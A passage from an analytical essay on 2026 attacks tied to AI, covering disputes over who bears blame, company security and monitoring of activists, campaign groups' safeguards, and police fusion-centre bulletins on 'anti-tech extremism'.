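| Ignored complaints | Possible, but nothing published shows that he had tried lawful routes and given up | Plausible, as the shooting came five days after officials approved a contested project |

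Tan treats the shooting at Gibson's home as another product of the extinction movement, but nothing about it supports that. The note expressed the most common local demand in American politics over AI, and most people who make that demand are worried about bills, water and noise. Tan bases his claim of a "predictable endpoint" on three incidents. Without this one, he has only the attack on Altman's home and Kirchner's alleged threats.

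The AI Daily Brief makes the opposite mistake by arguing that the extinction debate has very little to do with what is driving the violence, and that economic pain is the deeper cause. Economic anger may well explain why thousands of people on Instagram cheered the attack, but the alleged attacker, as far as anyone knows, wrote about extinction.

The influence of executives is harder to separate from that of campaigners. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, and he could have picked up that view from either group. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (Martin, 2026), which calls for less apocalyptic talk from everyone, notes how closely company leaders' warnings resemble the words of such manifestos. But executives combined the warning with a promise to build AI safely. The campaigners Moreno-Gama followed said that nobody could, and only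 their version makes the people building AI look like the whole problem.

### Whether the accusers apply one standard

Krishnan's accusation would also apply to his allies. If a firebomb is the logical outcome of saying that everyone dies, it is also the logical outcome of Altman telling an audience that the bad case is "lights-out for all of us". Users on X pointed this out to Krishnan at once. Tan's article blames campaigners, newspapers and politicians, but not the executives who said similar things. Weiss-Blatt's comments to Goldman are more careful than Tan's article, but they are only about campaigners.

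Andreessen is in the most awkward position. His 2023 manifesto called the deaths that slower AI would cause "a form of murder" and listed enemies. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* quotes his qualification that these enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people". A disturbed reader could still conclude that the people slowing AI down are murderers. Under the rule Andreessen applies to campaigners, he would be morally and legally responsible if such a reader attacked a regulator. He would have a good defence on both counts, as the campaigners do, because US law doesn't punish forecasts as incitement and he didn't ask anyone to hurt regulators.

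Critics of the industry aren't always consistent either. Gizmodo calls executives' warnings dangerous rhetoric. But if warnings of extinction are dangerous because of what listeners may do, a campaigner's warnings are dangerous too, even if they are sincere. Wright and Mowshowitz come closest to applying a single standard. Wright explicitly treats Brockman and Yudkowsky alike, and Mowshowitz applies his list to mainstream politicians of both parties as well as to his own side. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also avoided singling anyone out when she asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

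Yudkowsky thinks the standard for blame matters because of the incentives it creates. He accepts that society should penalize any faction for violence that might benefit it, since otherwise leaders could send out attackers and then disown them. But if the penalty is too automatic, the faction's opponents gain from provoking an attack, which he believes some accelerationists have tried to do. He still says his opponents have a right to argue that fear of extinction implies violence, though he thinks they are wrong.

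An X account called "John Doomer" suggests that the worry is plausible. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Obsolete reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the industry watchdog the Midas Project, connected the account to Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future. Lehane has said that he helped to set up Leading the Future but isn't involved in its daily work. There is no evidence that Moreno-Gama saw the post, or that Lehane or Brockman knew about the account. If the connection is right, though, a pro-industry group was publishing the same kind of language that several people associated with Leading the Future blamed campaigners for using.

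## How companies, campaigners and governments have responded

While people argued over who was to blame for past violence, companies, campaign groups and police were trying to identify the next attacker. This is difficult for all of them because many people are angry about AI, hardly any of them are dangerous, and the harmless majority can sound just as fierce.

### Guards and executive security

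Little is public about what AI companies spend on guards. The best figures come from older listed companies, which have had to tell shareholders what they spend protecting their top executives. Meta spent about $27 million on Mark Zuckerberg's security and private travel in 2024, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $8 million on Sundar Pichai's security. These figures predate the attacks of 2026, so they show roughly what it costs to protect a famous executive but not how companies have responded since. Anthropic went public only in November 2026, and its future filings may include a similar figure.

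Security guards at AI companies earn far less than the companies' threat analysts. The American Prospect reports that in late summer 2026 the guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's campuses authorised a strike over stalled pay talks, and their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic advised its staff to work from home. Full-time work at that rate pays about $46,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the lowest salary Anthropic was then offering an intelligence specialist.

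### What Anthropic monitors

The American Prospect reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to keep track of activists. The magazine's evidence included a job advertisement from August, which sought someone to identify, track and investigate global threats and listed "activism" alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states.

The magazine also found a 2025 podcast on which two Anthropic security managers talked to the head of Samdesk, a firm that sells alerts about emerging risks. One of the managers, Keon Ellison, described an executive's trip to a big city the year before. Samdesk gave Anthropic an hour's notice that organisers had brought a protest forward, and the security team sent the executive into the hotel another way. Anthropic was therefore watching protests well before anyone attacked Sam Altman's home. A speaker on the podcast also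 described the goal as "predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". The term "pre-crime", which many headlines used, is the magazine's.

Anthropic did not reply to the magazine. Ulaş (2026) writes in a summary line of *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* that the company rejects the claims, but this is unconfirmed. In July Anthropic had told the Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and said the process helped it notice escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people whose behaviour it later reported to police.

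This evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests near its staff and keeps track of some individuals. It doesn't show that the company has software that predicts crimes, or that it keeps files on people merely for organising a march. Checking when a public protest starts is ordinary security work, but keeping a file on the organiser would be much harder to defend. Outsiders don't know what makes someone a person of interest, how many people are on the list, how long they stay there or whether police ever receive the names of people who have only protested. The company was already tracking some of the people it reported. This counts only weakly in its favour without knowing how many of the people it tracked never did anything.

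In 2025, Anthropic reported a man to police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, the company told police he was going to kill everyone at Anthropic, but it would not hand over the messages. Police neither arrested nor charged him, and he later told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking.

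Calling the police seems right when someone claims to have a gun and names a target. Withholding the messages protected the user's privacy, but it left officers to rely on a summary written by the company he had supposedly threatened. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent could face heavy liability if a crime followed. He expects the pressure to report users to grow as AI companies become more hated, leading them to report people they shouldn't.

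### Changes in how executives speak

After the April attack, Altman asked for calmer language, and OpenAI's policy chief wanted the industry to explain AI's benefits better. In August, Amodei agreed that the public views AI negatively, but he doubted that leaders' warnings were the main cause and called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". This view is convenient for Amodei, who has given many such warnings, but it also fits the very low trust in AI companies that Anthropic's own survey found. If he is right, a friendlier tone will do little to restore trust, and news that his company tracks "activism" will damage it.

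The experts Combs cites object mainly to talk of AI as inevitable. The September calls for a slowdown address that objection better than any change of tone, but they don't do much to ease fear of unemployment, because people would still lose jobs, only more slowly.

### Concessions to local communities

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills, to replace more water than it uses, and to stop asking towns for property-tax breaks. That month OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at its Stargate sites. In February Anthropic said it would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need.

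These pledges have not visibly calmed local opposition. Opposition groups multiplied in the quarter when the companies made most of the pledges, though the number of groups then levelled off. In November, voters still backed restrictions in nearly every local ballot measure. Residents have little reason to rely on a national promise before they see the contract for their local site, and promises about bills don't address the noise from cooling fans.

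Developers have also made concessions on individual projects, such as the community benefits that St. Louis negotiated, but no published study compares similar towns with and without such concessions. A simple comparison could easily mislead, because developers probably offer the most where opposition is already strongest. Projects with generous terms could therefore meet more resistance than others even if the terms reduced it.

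### How PauseAI and Stop AI try to prevent violence

PauseAI and Stop AI want strangers to join, which limits how strictly they can vet people. Anyone can join PauseAI's public chat server, but PauseAI's protesters and PauseAI US's volunteers must pledge nonviolence. A pledge gives the group grounds to expel someone later, but a person planning an attack could still make one.

Most of the work therefore falls to moderators. PauseAI's moderators warned Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, but did not foresee an attack. If Garry Tan is right that they also deleted another member's complaint about violent rhetoric, that was a worse failure, because they ignored the kind of warning they most need.

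Moderators have poor options when a message is ambiguous. Reporting everyone who writes that it is time to act would give police too many useless tips, while banning a troubled person may send them somewhere with no moderators. Stop AI's firm answer to Moreno-Gama kept talk of violence off its forum, but nobody there seems to have found out why he had asked about violence.

Stop AI acted more decisively over its co-founder Sam Kirchner. In November 2025 it said it had expelled him after he allegedly assaulted another member, and that it had told police it feared for the safety of AI developers. People in the group knew Kirchner personally, which probably made the change in him easier to see. In a 2014 paper on 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that about 64% had told family or friends that they intended to act. Members who know whom to call may be a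 campaign group's most useful safeguard, though they won't help with someone who only reads the forum.

### The label of anti-technology extremism

US police and intelligence agencies began circulating warnings about the same danger. Many came from fusion centres, the roughly 80 offices set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 where federal, state and local agencies share information. In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from these centres, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The agencies were using a new category, "anti-tech violent extremism". Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* relays WIRED's finding that the term appears in no public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism.

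Two federal policies encouraged a broad view of the threat. In September 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-7, directing agencies to investigate political violence with particular attention to views such as "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". In May 2026 the administration ranked violent left-wing extremists among the top threats to the country in its counterterrorism strategy. These policies don't prove that the White House asked for reports on critics of AI. Fusion centres belong to states and cities, and new attacks or building projects could have prompted them to write about data centres anyway.

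The Intercept obtained a bulletin by Philadelphia's fusion centre, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center. It seems to date from 4 December 2025, four months before the attacks on the homes of Altman and the Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes the bulletin's examples of worrying posts: one from a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the war on thinking machines in *Dune*.

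| Agency | Threat it described | Lawful conduct it treated as a sign of danger or a possible start to violence |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau | civil unrest and anti-technology violence within five years | large protests |
| Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center | "adversarial actors" around data centres | observing and photographing them |
| A fusion centre in Western Pennsylvania | foreign states, criminals and "environmental extremists" | none reported |
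| Delaware Valley Intelligence Center | physical and cyber attacks by "domestic violent extremists" | "disruptive First Amendment activity" |

The agencies only partly separated lawful protest from violence. The New York bureau wrote of protests that might "devolve into civil unrest", which at least treats protest and unrest as different things. It also highlighted the case of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the group linked to several killings. But according to Gizmodo, several fusion centres also monitored town halls and budget meetings where residents complain about data centres. Tom's Hardware reports in *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* that the Western Pennsylvania centre combined sabotage with worries about cryptocurrency mining and front companies. This makes it hard to tell what officers should look for.

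Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) highlights the Northern Virginia centre's list. "Observation" and "photography" probably come from the national standard for suspicious-activity reports, which police have applied to many kinds of site for years. That standard warns that both activities are usually lawful and that officers need specific facts before reporting anyone. The warning is important here because a neighbour preparing for a planning hearing has good reason to photograph a data centre.

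### Early warning and its costs

Philadelphia police say that such bulletins are a routine way to share public information. Their spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss the bulletin itself in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026), but said such assessments provide "situational awareness" and don't treat protected speech as a crime. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and federal crimes, or who threaten national security. The centre in Philadelphia thought hostility might become violent, but it had only "medium confidence" in the threat and no specific information about plans against any site nearby.

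Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, calls suspicious-activity reports "incredibly unreliable" because officers can read their own biases into vague or innocent behaviour. Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer in Philadelphia, accuses police of demonising communities that oppose data centres. On the right, The Blaze calls the monitoring "disgraceful" and says the agencies based the new category largely on a few unverified threats against politicians. That account understates the problem, because by then police had found evidence of gunfire at Gibson's house and prosecutors had charged a man over the attack on Altman's house.

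Whether police can find a dangerous person without suspecting thousands of harmless people depends mostly on how widely they look. As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 people post about burning down data centres and one of them means it. An analyst who has a 90% chance of recognising that person, and who wrongly suspects 10% of the others, will flag about 50 harmless people and probably the dangerous one. Police can check 50 people discreetly. If the analyst applies the same skill to 50,000 people who attend hearings or photograph buildings, the analyst will flag about 5,000 harmless people, and the dangerous person may not even be among the 50,000.

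Police have taken a similar approach to other local disputes. Koebler (2026), in *Cops Warned to Look for ‘Suspicious Behavior’ From People Opposing Flock*, reports on a document that told officers to expect "emotional confrontations" at council meetings about Flock's surveillance cameras. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, sees a national pattern, in which a presidential order has turned post-2001 cooperation between local police and federal agencies against the administration's political opponents. If she is right, assurances from local police are less reliable, because the police can't control how federal agencies use shared information.

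### Critical infrastructure and foreign agents

Some groups want the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a category that includes dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that this would allow companies and federal police to exchange more information about US citizens. Unnamed sources in the article think the main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics. Boguslaw wrote both WIRED's article on the leaked documents and the Prospect's investigation of Anthropic, so much of what is known about this monitoring depends on one reporter's work.

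Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called for the designation in August, argues that almost every other critical sector now depends on AI. The Prospect describes the group as one of AI's boosters, although it has mostly campaigned for stricter rules on AI companies. Information technology has been on the official list of critical sectors for years, so many data centres arguably qualify already. A new designation could help protect them from cyberattacks. It could also expose protesters to more monitoring, depending on what the order allows agencies to share. A limit on sharing information about lawful protest would address much of that objection.

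The federal government has also suggested that some opposition is foreign. In September 2026 Trump blamed China for opposition to AI in a series of posts. Two days after the first post, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026) concludes in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* that the warning was aimed at AI's opponents, though it named no particular protests. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. US foreign-agent laws generally apply to people acting at a foreign government's request or under its direction, so opposing a data centre doesn't by itself make a farmer China's agent, even if China welcomes the opposition. But a farmer who doesn't know this might decide not to protest for fear of prosecution.

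### Whether securitisation leads to violence

Securitisation means treating a political dispute as a matter for police and intelligence services. Some critics think it makes violence more likely, because people who come under suspicion for lawful protest lose faith in protesting lawfully. This idea fits the survey evidence about people who give up on politics, but the evidence from the policing of earlier movements is mixed.

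In the mid-2000s the FBI called environmental and animal-rights extremism the leading domestic terrorism threat. An investigation called Operation Backfire then led to charges against more than a dozen people over arsons by the Earth Liberation Front and its allies. By the end of the decade, large arsons in the movement's name had become rare. In Britain, police arrested the leaders of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign that had harassed and threatened employees of an animal-testing company and its suppliers. Courts jailed them for blackmail in 2009, and the campaign closed in 2014. The arrests may not have caused either decline, but both cases are evidence that tough policing does not reliably lead to more violence.

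Those investigations concerned crimes that had already happened, and Operation Backfire relied on a former member who secretly recorded old friends. Broad monitoring has a much worse record. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of groups including Greenpeace and PETA. He found no evidence that the FBI had chosen them for their views, but concluded that it had opened some cases on weak grounds and classified nonviolent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism". Sledge and Biddle recall that Pennsylvania's governor apologised the same year because the state had paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups such as fracking opponents. A 2012 Senate inquiry examined 13 months of fusion-centre reports and found none that had helped disrupt an active terrorist plot.

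These cases show wasted effort and harm to lawful campaigners, but not a rise in violence. Better evidence that government measures can increase violence comes from Northern Ireland, where Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) compared six British counterterrorism measures and found more support for backlash than for deterrence. But those measures included imprisonment without trial, which is much more severe than an intelligence bulletin about Facebook posts.

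When Jessica Reznicek admitted in 2017 to damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline, she said she had first tried public hearings, petitions and civil disobedience. She had an obvious reason to say she had no choice, but she complained that lawful methods had failed, not that police were watching her. If that frustration drives people to sabotage, arresting residents at council meetings and closing public comment could do more to provoke violence than a bulletin most opponents will never see.
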